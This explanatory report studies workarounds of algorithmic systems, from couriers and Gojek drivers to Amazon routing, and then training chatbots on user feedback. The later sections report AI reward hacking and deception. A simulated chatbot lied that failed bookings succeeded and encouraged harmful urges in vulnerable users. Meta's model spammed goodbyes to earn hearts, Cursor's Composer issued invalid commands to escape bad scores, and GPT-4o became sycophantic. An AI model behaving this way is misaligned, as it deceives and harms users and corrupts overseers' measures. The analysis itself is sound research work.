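Politeness also takes many forms. The prompts in *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study across several languages and models, include compliments on the chatbot's expertise and apologies for imposing on it. Many are requests for an overview of a subject, such as the benefits and risks of gene editing, and the answers can't be scored like a multiple-choice exam. The Wharton result for "please" might not apply to such requests or to newer models.

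### How an average of zero can sustain a ritual

A phrase that makes no difference on average can still have a large effect for one person. Suppose that 100 people each use a chatbot for a different task, which it gets right half the time. Adding a certain phrase has these effects:

| People | Success without the phrase | Success with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 80% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |
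| 10 | 50% | 20% |

The average is 50% with or without the phrase. But someone in the top row who tries the task about 40 times each way will probably conclude, correctly, that the phrase helps. People in the bottom row will drop it, and most of the rest will have nothing to report. Some of the people who still recommend it will therefore have good evidence from their own work.

People who find that a phrase helps on one task go wrong when they use it for everything else, where it is only a ritual, or tell others that it works in general. An employee who cites their own results and a sceptic who cites the average could argue about this indefinitely, even though both are right about the data.

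Testing many questions also makes it easy to mistake chance for an effect of wording. If a model gets each of 198 questions right half the time, two sets of 100 runs on the same question will typically differ by about 7 percentage points through chance alone. The largest of the 198 differences will be around 20 points, even if the wording has no effect. Anyone who picks out the most dramatic example therefore needs to test it again on fresh runs before believing it. Retesting is worth the effort for a company that sends the same prompt thousands of times a day, but not for a person with a single question.

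### Livelihoods and communities

Little was at stake in most of these experiments, whereas a driver whose trick fails may lose their account. Higher stakes could lead to more gaming or less, because they increase both the reward for a successful trick and the damage from getting caught. Goergen and colleagues advertised real work on Upwork, a freelancing site, and found a small shift towards analytical self-descriptions among 278 applicants. But they couldn't guarantee random assignment, and the applicants were competing for one short job.

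Experiments also tend to tell participants how an algorithm works, which users would otherwise have to work out slowly. Cen and colleagues told people which signals counted. In Nairobi, the researchers held focus groups to find the best ways of changing phone behaviour, then discussed these methods with participants when they joined. This was a sensible substitute for the tips borrowers would eventually share, but it can't show who would have discovered the tricks, who would have heard about them, or how many false ones would also have spread. Two five-minute sessions are also far shorter than the months Hanoi drivers spent "taming" their app.

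Folk norms were mostly absent as well. The Kenyan app invited participants to act like high earners, so they had no reason to wonder whether doing so was cheating. Nobody lost an order or a shift because another participant succeeded, and the researchers didn't close anyone's account. Even couriers who condemn fake orders might have been happy to take the money under these conditions.

Researchers could study norms experimentally, but they would have to assign whole communities to different conditions, because people in the same chat group influence each other. Suppose they recruit 1,000 couriers in 20 groups of 50 and give half the groups accurate information about how the app ranks couriers. If a fifth of the variation in behaviour lies between groups, the 1,000 couriers provide about as much information as 93 unconnected people. An experiment large enough to detect a modest change in norms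 would need many more groups. It would probably also need the cooperation of the company that runs the app, even though the couriers would be learning to game it.

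## What a workaround can show about a system's objective

A workaround can look like proof that designers gave a system the wrong objective. The argument runs as follows:

1. People depart from the intended use of the system, at some cost to themselves.
2. They wouldn't accept that cost for nothing, so the system must be failing to give them something they value.
3. A system with the right objective would provide it, so the objective is misspecified.

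In a case Alter retells, an international hotel chain limited email attachments on its staff network to 2 or 4 megabytes and blocked common social networking features, which made it hard for marketing staff to keep in touch with customers. One marketing manager personally paid for a private connection to use from home, with the tacit support of the hotel's general manager. The marketing manager must have thought the connection was worth at least what it cost.

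But people can be wrong about what a workaround gets them. When the clerk saves every form twice, the second save probably does nothing. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that an observer can't infer what someone wants from their behaviour without also assuming something about how well they pursue it. The clerk might want quicker repairs and misunderstand the software, or might understand it perfectly and just enjoy saving files. The clicks would be the same in both cases, and a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to choose between them. Ruling out the second explanation takes some prior knowledge of clerks.

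The inference from an unmet need to a misspecified objective is even weaker. The hotel chain may have known that its limits would annoy marketing staff and decided that security or the cost of bandwidth mattered more. Or someone in the IT department may have entered a lower limit than intended.

"Misspecified" also has a strict technical sense. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls an objective misspecified whenever it fails to rank results in the order the developers really prefer. The housing office's five-day target is misspecified in this sense if it ranks a fixed tap above a bedroom free of mould. But almost any practical objective will rank some results wrongly, so it is more useful to ask whether the wrong rankings change what the system does, and how much harm follows.

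### Five explanations and a test for each

The same workaround can have at least five explanations, and each makes a prediction that an investigator could check. The table gives one example of each from earlier in this report.

| Explanation | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The objective omits something that matters | Add it to the objective at some sites; the workaround should decline there | Employees who padded their queries to meet a quota that ignored usefulness |
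| The objective suits the operator but conflicts with the user's interest | Show the operator what the workaround achieves; the operator will still want to stop it | Police officers who obscured data about their own movements |
| The user is dodging a legitimate limit | Compare the harm when people get past the limit with the harm when they don't | Instagram users who respelled restricted eating-disorder hashtags |
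| The user holds a false folk theory | Show some users how the system works; they should stop | Participants in the data-entry experiment who discarded data because they thought a box took only one value |
| The interface or data are faulty, though the objective is sound | Correct the fault and leave the objective alone; the workaround should stop | The film fan in the formal model, whom the service could only file under three crude types |

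It usually makes sense to look for faulty data or a faulty form first, because these are often easy to fix. Alter mentions a purchasing system that couldn't issue an order for zero dollars, so staff entered five dollars whenever a supplier offered something free. Letting the form accept zero would end this workaround without anyone having to rethink what the company wants from its purchasing.

Workarounds that evade a limit are harder to judge. In five nursing homes that Alter describes, the ordering software blocked excessive doses of medicine. Staff often got around this by entering several smaller doses of the same drug instead of discussing the order with a pharmacist or doctor. A pharmacist could review 100 of these orders afterwards. If most were dangerous, the staff were evading a legitimate limit. If nearly all were right for the patient, the limit was probably too strict, and the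 case belongs with the workarounds for faulty data.

Some cases fit several explanations at once. The account therapy that Mustika and Savirani describe may be partly a fix for a slow phone, partly a way to avoid the penalty for refusing orders and partly a mistake. Putting such a case in one row would hide most of what is interesting about it. An investigator could instead test the parts separately, for instance by clearing the memory on some phones and accepting every order on others.

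### Why couriers leave the planned route

Investigators often can't run a clean test and have to weigh incomplete evidence. Suppose a parcel company's couriers keep leaving the route its software has planned, and managers consider two explanations. The software may lack data on parking and send couriers to streets where they can't stop. Or the couriers, who are paid per parcel, may be putting off awkward stops to earn more. The managers have no reason to favour either explanation, so they give each a starting probability of 0.5.

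They then notice that the deviations cluster at certain addresses. They judge that this would be 80% likely if parking data were missing, because bad parking stays in the same place, and 20% likely if couriers were shirking. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's probability by how strongly it predicted the evidence, then divides by the total. The probability of missing data becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

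Next, the company tries paying by the hour, and the deviations persist. The managers put the likelihood of this at 0.7 if data are missing and 0.3 if couriers are shirking, since shirking no longer raises their pay. The probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90

*Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev, 2026) studies couriers at a large Indian delivery company who sometimes shirk even though their salary is nearly fixed. For example, they record that a customer was unavailable without going to the address. One courier's bonus for a month was 184 rupees ($2.27), so these couriers have little to gain except less work, and hourly pay would not change that. This evidence looks fairly conclusive, but it depends heavily on what the managers mean by shirking.

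If shirking includes saving effort, the deviations might be just as likely to persist under hourly pay as they would be with missing data, in which case the trial can't help distinguish the two explanations. The clustering is also weaker evidence of missing data, because a courier who wants an easy day will avoid the same awkward addresses each time. If the likelihood of clustering under shirking is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the final probability of missing data is only 0.57.

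The managers may also have left out the true explanation. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) cites research showing that drivers tend to follow routes they use often, even when these aren't the shortest. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) says the order of a driver's stops may reflect knowledge of the area "or merely a preference". Suppose habit is initially as likely as each of the two original explanations, and would make clustering 60% likely and persistence 90% likely. The probability that missing data is the explanation then falls from 0.90 to 0.48, and the probability that habit is the explanation is 0.47.

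More detailed records would help more than further arithmetic. The company in the study by Arora and colleagues identifies fake excuses by checking where the courier was when entering them and whether the call records show calls to the customer. Location data could also help identify real parking problems, since a courier who circles the block twice and stops round the corner leaves a different trace from one who never goes near the street. But the traces won't always be clear, because location errors and vague addresses are common in India.

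Missing parking data and a misspecified objective are different faults, so a probability of 0.90 for the first would not be a probability of 0.90 for the second. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) notes that most classical planning methods minimise travel time, distance or cost, whereas expert drivers also think about parking spots, petrol stations and narrow streets. If the company's software minimises the total time needed to deliver the parcels, it has the right objective but lacks the data. If it minimises only driving time, parking data won't change its routes, because the objective doesn't include time spent looking for a space. The company could test this by loading parking data for a few neighbourhoods and seeing whether the routes change.

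When couriers change a planned route, their version isn't necessarily better for the company. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) points out that couriers may be using local knowledge or suiting themselves, and that their changes can waste fuel and time and disrupt the order in which staff packed the van.

### Relaxing a rule to see what disappears

The trial of hourly pay tested whether couriers would behave differently with one pressure removed. Gong and colleagues describe the cut in the query quota as a similar diagnostic, because most of the queries that disappeared were padding. The parcel company could suspend its delivery-time target for two months at a randomly chosen half of its depots. If couriers there stop riding the wrong way down one-way streets, the target was probably the reason they did it. If they keep avoiding the same ten addresses, they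 have some other reason for doing so.

Relaxing a rule shows what behavior the rule was causing, but not whether the rule was bad. If a city abolished its speed limits, drivers would stop braking just before the cameras, but that wouldn't be a reason to abolish the limits.

Removing a rule can also end useful behaviour. If the housing office made "cause of fault" an optional field, the false storm codes would disappear, but so would many true entries about burst pipes. An evaluation that counted only the false codes would overstate the benefit of the change. Habits can outlast a rule, so an investigator who stops looking after a week may wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect.

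This test is too dangerous for some rules, such as a block on overdoses that nurses evade. A safer version keeps the protection but relaxes one burden that comes with the rule. For example, the nursing homes could arrange for a pharmacist to answer within a minute. If staff still split the doses, they weren't doing it just to avoid a long wait.

### Reading a stated objective as a clue

While these tests start from what users do, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the objective a designer wrote down and treats it as evidence of what the designer intended. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests it on lawns and dirt paths, and it doesn't occur to her to penalise lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows her objective literally, it may drive straight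 in.

A more cautious robot would consider where Alice had tested it. An objective with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so her leaving the penalty out is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The robot should treat both objectives as possible and go around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a probability. Let *w*\* be the weights that Alice really puts on things like speed and grass, *w̃* the weights she wrote down, and *M̃* the environment she had in mind. Let *φ̃* be the average results when a robot follows *w̃* in that environment, such as how much grass it crosses. They assume that

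*P*(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(*β* *w*\* · *φ̃*)

Alice is more likely to write down an objective if it gives good results, by her real standards, in the environment she was thinking of. The number *β* measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible *w*\*, given the objective she wrote. In simulations on a small grid, robots that combined this method with cautious planning avoided lava, even when Alice had given them no way to label it.

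By the same reasoning, workarounds that appear mainly in places unlike those the designers tested deserve more attention, because they are better evidence of a gap in the objective than workarounds that are equally common everywhere. Suppose designers tested the parcel company's software in suburbs, where couriers park outside every door. Minimising driving time and minimising total time produce the same routes there, so the designers' choice of driving time is no evidence that they wanted to ignore parking. In the city centre, one route might take three minutes of driving and ten of parking, and another six minutes of driving and one of parking. Software that minimises driving time would choose the first, although it takes 13 minutes in total instead of seven.

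A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers an objective from someone's actions. Applied to couriers, it would infer what the couriers want, which may differ from what the company wants. Managers would have to provide information about the company's objective, for instance by saying which of the two city-centre routes they prefer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) turns this idea into a method in which designers compare possible objectives.

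In inverse reinforcement learning, many objectives often fit the same behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies the method to language models, reports that putting more emphasis on a model's failures reduces the number of candidate objectives. A delivery company might likewise learn more from the few dozen addresses where its plans go wrong than from thousands of uneventful stops.

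### Gaps that designers should expect

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that misspecified objectives, like the one in the lava example, are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so more careful engineering would mostly not prevent them. The paper compares objectives with contracts, which lawyers and economists have long accepted nobody can make complete. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 may have no clause about hurricanes or rotten peas, yet both parties would expect exceptions for them.

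If so, a workaround that reveals a gap in an objective is no surprise, and the designers' next step depends on why the gap exists. Several of the reasons that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list could apply to parking:

- The designers never thought of it. A single courier's complaint may be enough to correct this.
- They thought of it but judged the data too expensive to collect. The workarounds help to show whether they were right. If 200 couriers each lose ten minutes a day, the gap costs the company about 33 hours of work daily.
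- They couldn't express it in a form the software can use. A courier may know which residents don't mind a van across the drive for two minutes, and it may be best to leave such decisions to the courier.
- They planned to revise the objective after launch. In that case, the deviations are the information they were waiting for.

When a contract has a gap, the parties and the courts fill it from custom and law. Routing software can't fill its own gaps this way, so couriers fill them. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025) similarly presents workarounds as a way of completing a system rather than as disobedience. It is one insider's account of generative AI in an organisation, and people who improvise at work may judge their own improvisations kindly. But it fits Alter's observation that workarounds occur even where everyone's goals are fully aligned, as with the clerk and the mould.

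### Whose objective counts

A workaround can be a sensible response when users' goals conflict with an objective that the operator doesn't want to change. Inside Indonesia's *Single fighters* reports that ride-hailing algorithms there changed in 2020 to reward drivers who worked consistently long hours and got high ratings. Drivers who logged off because they were ill, or to collect their children from school, couldn't rise from a basic account to silver, gold or platinum.

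If a mother in this position rents a second account, that is good evidence that the objective conflicts with her interests. It is much weaker evidence that the company has misjudged its own interests, since it may value a reliable supply of drivers more than it values her. Other road users have an interest in drivers not working while exhausted, so their view may differ from both hers and the company's.

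Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include designers, users and other affected people among those whose values matter. They also draw on a result from economics that individual preferences alone can't settle what is best for society, so somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue. Any objective will therefore be wrong for some people, and anyone who claims that an objective is misspecified needs to specify for whom.

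Workarounds are a poor way to judge a system's objective, because only people with access to the system can use them. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of 16 American workers, points out that the person who uses a workplace system may not have chosen it or benefit from it. The bankers in the study had to explain automated loan decisions to customers. If a banker altered an application until the software approved it, the customer might get a loan and the bank a bad debt, but the customer couldn't make those changes. Defendants likewise can't override their risk scores, although judges can.

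It seems reasonable to let the operator decide what counts as a mistake when only the operator's money is at stake. This is much harder to defend when the system causes problems for people who never agreed to them, such as the residents of a street where couriers park on the pavement.

### When nobody works around a system

A system may have no workarounds because its objective is good or because its users can't work around the system. Alter's preconditions for a workaround include being able to think of an alternative and carry it out. Some workers interviewed by Lee and colleagues had to justify their decision when they departed from the software's recommendation, but not when they followed it. Under those conditions, a bad objective could remain in place for years without producing many workarounds.

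Suppose a manager thinks a system's objective is equally likely to be good or bad, and sees no workarounds. If the objective is good, the chance of seeing none is 0.8. If workarounds are easy and safe, the chance of seeing none with a bad objective might be only 0.2, so the probability that the objective is good rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the company punishes every deviation, the chance of seeing none with a bad objective might be 0.7, and the probability that the objective is good rises only to 0.53.

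Workers may also resist while appearing to comply. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), an ethnography of an Amazon warehouse that tracks its workers' labour, found that consent and resistance often occurred together. A manager who sees workers meeting their targets therefore can't assume that the workers accept those targets, or that the numbers measure what they appear to measure.

The Indian delivery company's app lets couriers mark a parcel as "not attempted", but Arora and colleagues found that they seldom do, partly because they fear a reprimand. Managers expect them to attempt every parcel, however long it takes. Anyone who looked only at how often couriers use that remark would wrongly conclude that they reach almost every address, when some are leaving parcels untouched or inventing absent customers. The company could test the effect of this fear by promising, at half its delivery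 centres, not to reprimand anyone for using the remark. If fake excuses fell there as honest ones rose, the company would have reason to examine the workload as closely as the couriers' conduct.

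## Systems that were changed or trained on users' workarounds

The housing office could respond to its false storm codes in three ways. It could redesign the form by adding an "unknown" option. It could retrain its scoring software on the clerks' comments so that it recognises mould filed as storm damage. Or it could close the loophole by rejecting storm codes in weeks without a storm. Real companies have tried all three, but they have rarely published evidence that the result was better for anyone.

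### What Gojek adopted

Gojek copied automatic job acceptance from drivers' unofficial apps and called its version "autobid", according to an article by Qadri quoted in Pixel Envy's *Gojek Drivers Use Third-Party ‘Tuyul’ Apps to Improve Their Working Conditions*. Gojek's *Driver Handbook* (2026) for drivers in Singapore still describes autobid.

Autobid spared drivers from answering each request by hand, and Gojek got drivers who took whatever it sent. But drivers who accepted everything also accepted bad orders, such as food from a mall where they had to pay for parking.

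Gojek agreed to pass some of those parking fees on to customers after a campaign by Gojek on Twitt, an informal group that some early drivers formed in 2017, according to the Pulitzer Center. Gojek now pays drivers for parking reports, which are much better data than refused orders because a driver might refuse an order for many reasons besides parking.

Gojek now also sends representatives to ask drivers at their base camps about planned changes. It has given some community leaders paid side jobs and early access to new features, which may make them less willing to criticise the company.

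There seem to be no published figures on whether autobid or the parking change raised drivers' earnings. The parking change applied only at some malls, so Gojek could have evaluated it fairly easily by comparing refusals there with refusals at other malls, before and after the change.

### What Gojek and Amazon tried to stop

Gojek did not adopt the most popular unofficial feature, the false location. It suspends the accounts of drivers it catches using one, and warns that modified apps "do not deliver on their claims" and are a security risk. But its penalty for inactivity applied even to drivers who were ill with covid, so ill drivers still have a reason to look for another workaround, whether or not the warning is right.

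Fake orders are a better target for enforcement. VOI's *Gojek Adds New Safety Features So Ojol Drivers Cannot Get Fictional Orders* describes how Gojek uses machine learning to detect them and lets drivers report them in the app. Drivers who have lost status because of someone else's fake order despise the practice, so they have a reason to report it.

In 2026, Amazon warehouse managers were bypassing an algorithm that decides how many staff to put where. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, some complained that it recommended staffing cuts after brief dips in the number of packages, or pulled workers away from urgent areas. The managers' workarounds may contain useful information, but Amazon chose enforcement, which one of its planning documents called "our highest-leverage mechanism".

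If Amazon stops all overrides, it will also stop collecting examples of where managers think the algorithm is wrong. Copying the managers' overrides would also be risky. One manager asked whether the software understood that a large man was better at a certain task than a small 67-year-old woman. The question could reflect knowledge of two workers or prejudice about age and size. Amazon could find out more by recording the reason for each override and checking what happened to the packages.

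### Learning from the routes drivers took

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which offered $175,000 in prizes. Amazon's software already planned a route for each van, but drivers often departed from it. They knew where to park, when traffic was bad and which stops went well together. Amazon hoped that software could learn some of this from the routes experienced drivers took.

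*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021), by the winning team, describes the contest data. Amazon released 6,112 routes from 17 American depots, averaging 148 stops each. For every route, contestants could see the order in which the driver made the stops and the estimated travel time between any two of them. They then had to predict the drivers' order of stops on about 3,000 hidden routes that Amazon had graded as high quality. A prediction identical to the driver's route scored 0, and a random order scored about 0.92.

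A team from Amazon's cloud computing division explains one way to do this. The method of Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, works as follows:

1. Group the stops by zone, a small area containing a few stops. Drivers usually finish one zone before starting the next.
2. From past routes, estimate how likely each zone is to come next, given the zones a driver has just visited.
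3. Build a new route one zone at a time. For each possible next zone, sketch out the rest of the route and choose the zone that makes the whole sequence most probable.
4. Within each zone, use an ordinary route planner to find a quick order for the stops.

This scored 0.0374, close to the prize-winners' scores. Cook and colleagues won with 0.0248, using a conventional route planner with penalties for routes that broke patterns found in the drivers' data.

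Neither score shows that the predicted routes were better, because a program that copied the drivers perfectly would score 0 whether or not their routes were good. On 1,107 routes that Cook and colleagues used for testing, the estimated travel time averaged 204 minutes for the drivers' routes and 181 minutes for the quickest possible routes. The drivers may have saved more than those 23 minutes by parking easily and finding parcels faster, or they may have wasted some of that time.

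The scoring could even penalise an improvement. When Cook and colleagues made their program respect customers' delivery windows, its score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215 because the drivers had missed hundreds of those windows. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) also criticises the competition for ignoring the total cost of a route. Researchers still use the data in much the same way. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) extracts readable rules from the drivers' routes but judges those rules by how well they predict other routes.

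It is also unclear how much of the pattern came from the drivers. Amazon didn't release the routes it had originally proposed, so nobody outside the company can tell where drivers departed from them. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have partly recovered Amazon's own planning process. This seems likely, because in a later version of the program, rules built around Amazon's zone labels produced about five-sixths of the improvement over taking the quickest route.

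Amazon could settle the matter by giving the predicted routes to randomly chosen drivers and comparing their working hours, failed deliveries and accidents with those of other drivers.

### Predicting when packers will change the box

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran an experiment of this kind. Its software tells warehouse workers which box to use for an order and how to arrange the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slowed packing.

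The researchers distinguish two kinds of departure. In an information deviation, the worker has information the software lacks and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly. For example, the items might fit in the small box only if the worker arranges them like a puzzle.

The team trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then changed the software's instructions for those packages in advance. They tested this by randomly assigning orders to the old or new algorithm. Among packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

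The packing time is more convincing than the number of switches. If the software recommends a larger box first, the worker has less reason to switch, so switches could fall without any real benefit. The overall saving will be smaller than 4.5%, since that figure covers only the targeted packages. If they made up a tenth of all packages, the warehouse would save about 0.45% of its packing time. Larger boxes also use more cardboard and take up more space in a van, which would offset some of the gain.

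Sun and colleagues' algorithm takes into account what packers are likely to do, even where following the original instruction would have been better.

This approach would be dangerous in a courtroom. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. A risk tool trained to predict those overrides would mainly learn to repeat the judges' mistakes. The other 10% of judges might be worth learning from, but identifying them requires data on what defendants did after release.

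### How a rephrased request becomes a training signal

Chatbot companies can collect far more feedback than a warehouse can. The details vary, but a typical process has these steps:

1. A user leaves a trace. They might click a thumbs-up, delete a suggested line of code or ask the same question in different words.
2. Software turns the trace into a label. A thumbs-up might count as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. For a rephrased question, another language model may read the conversation and decide whether the user was dissatisfied.
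3. Engineers use many such labels to train a reward model, which predicts how users would react to an answer it hasn't seen before.
4. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. Other reward models may score the same answers, or answers to other prompts, for qualities such as safety.
5. A training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.
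6. The company tests the new version and releases it, and users start leaving new traces.

Step 2 can easily go wrong because people rephrase questions for different reasons. Some do it because the answer was wrong, and others because they have thought of a better question. Someone who follows prompt folklore and repeats a question with "please" added leaves a similar record.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of these later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to find the feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that human readers had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

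Praise was unreliable in a different way. On one of the two sites studied, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the chatbot's safety limits. Users thanked the chatbot when it did something it should have refused, so a company that trained on all praise would reward those answers.

The content of complaints was only sometimes useful for training. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. In one comparison, showing the stronger model the complaints raised a smaller model's score on a set of short questions from 6.4 to 6.9. On longer and harder questions, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 the smaller model had scored before any of this training. This may be because the smaller model learned to guess at unstated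 wishes, which doesn't help when the instructions are already clear.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta tested this kind of training on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million examples, a tenth of which had them.

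They compared three versions of the chatbot. All had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight for hearts differed:

| Weight for hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also started ending conversations when there was no reason to, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Goodbyes were a way to get more hearts, because users often leave one as they finish a conversation. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

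The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Yet when Han and colleagues used it to predict how many hearts ten versions of the chatbot would get, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real numbers. A model can therefore predict a proxy very well without measuring what the proxy stands for. The helpfulness score, from a model trained on expert annotators' judgements, revealed the loss.

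### Training on users who are easy to fool

Stronger training on approval could do more harm than a few unnecessary goodbyes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but failed, with an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told of a failure, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

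In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made only some of them give good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged these urges. Even when those users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Behaviour like this is hard to detect. If a tester reads 50 random conversations, there is a 36% chance that none involve a user from the vulnerable 2%. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after the harmful training.

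Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not always. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. It is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't show how many real users would give harmful advice a good rating, or how today's much larger models would behave under the same training.

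### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, far too sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced anger and doubt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control.

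For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has 20%, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, although neither answer has changed.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

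OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help, but someone who enjoys flattery could stay satisfied for months. An outside commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argues that training on thumbs ratings or user trials will inevitably produce flattery. Meta's results suggest that the amount of weight matters, since the version with less weight on hearts had milder side effects. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much user ratings contributed.

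### Code that stays in the file

Programming offers some better signals. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how the company behind the programming tool Cursor trains its model Composer on users' behaviour. It reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a trial on users, the trained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

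Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. The engineers had been discarding any example in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to open a file. The model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers corrected the scoring in both cases.

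Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real rather than simulated, because real users are trying to get something done. This is plausible for code that fails as soon as someone runs it, but less convincing for mistakes that users don't notice, like the failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment. An edit may also survive for weeks because nobody has reviewed it.

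### What developers disclose

Developers are now more open about which user data they may train on. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*, when a user rates one of Claude's answers with a thumbs up or down, the company may store the whole conversation for up to five years, separated from the user's ID, and may train on it. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that Anthropic's terms have also allowed training on ordinary conversations since 25 September 2025, unless the user turns this off.

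European rules also require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the official template covers whether they used data from people's interactions with their products. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is one such summary. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that many developers had yet to publish one.

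People may know that a company trained on user interactions without knowing how much weight it gave them or how they changed the model. The most useful information on this has come from voluntary accounts by companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Cursor. After the flattery episode, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to describe the known limitations of its updates.

### Which changes had an independent check

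A company that learns from users' behaviour needs a separate measure of whether the result is good. Otherwise, it can only tell whether it has got better at predicting or pleasing those users.

| Change | What the operator learned from | Independent measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gojek's autobid and parking policy | Unofficial apps and complaints | None published | Unknown |
| Amazon's routing challenge | Routes that drivers took | None published | Accurate predictions; effect on deliveries unknown |
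| Alibaba's packing software | Switches to larger boxes | Packing time | Faster packing of targeted orders |
| Meta's chatbot | Hearts | Helpfulness score | More hearts, less helpful answers |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs ratings, among other things | Expert testers' impressions, which OpenAI overruled | Withdrawn within days |
| Cursor's Composer | Edits and follow-up messages | Coding tests before release; response time | Slightly more edits kept and faster responses; test scores not given |

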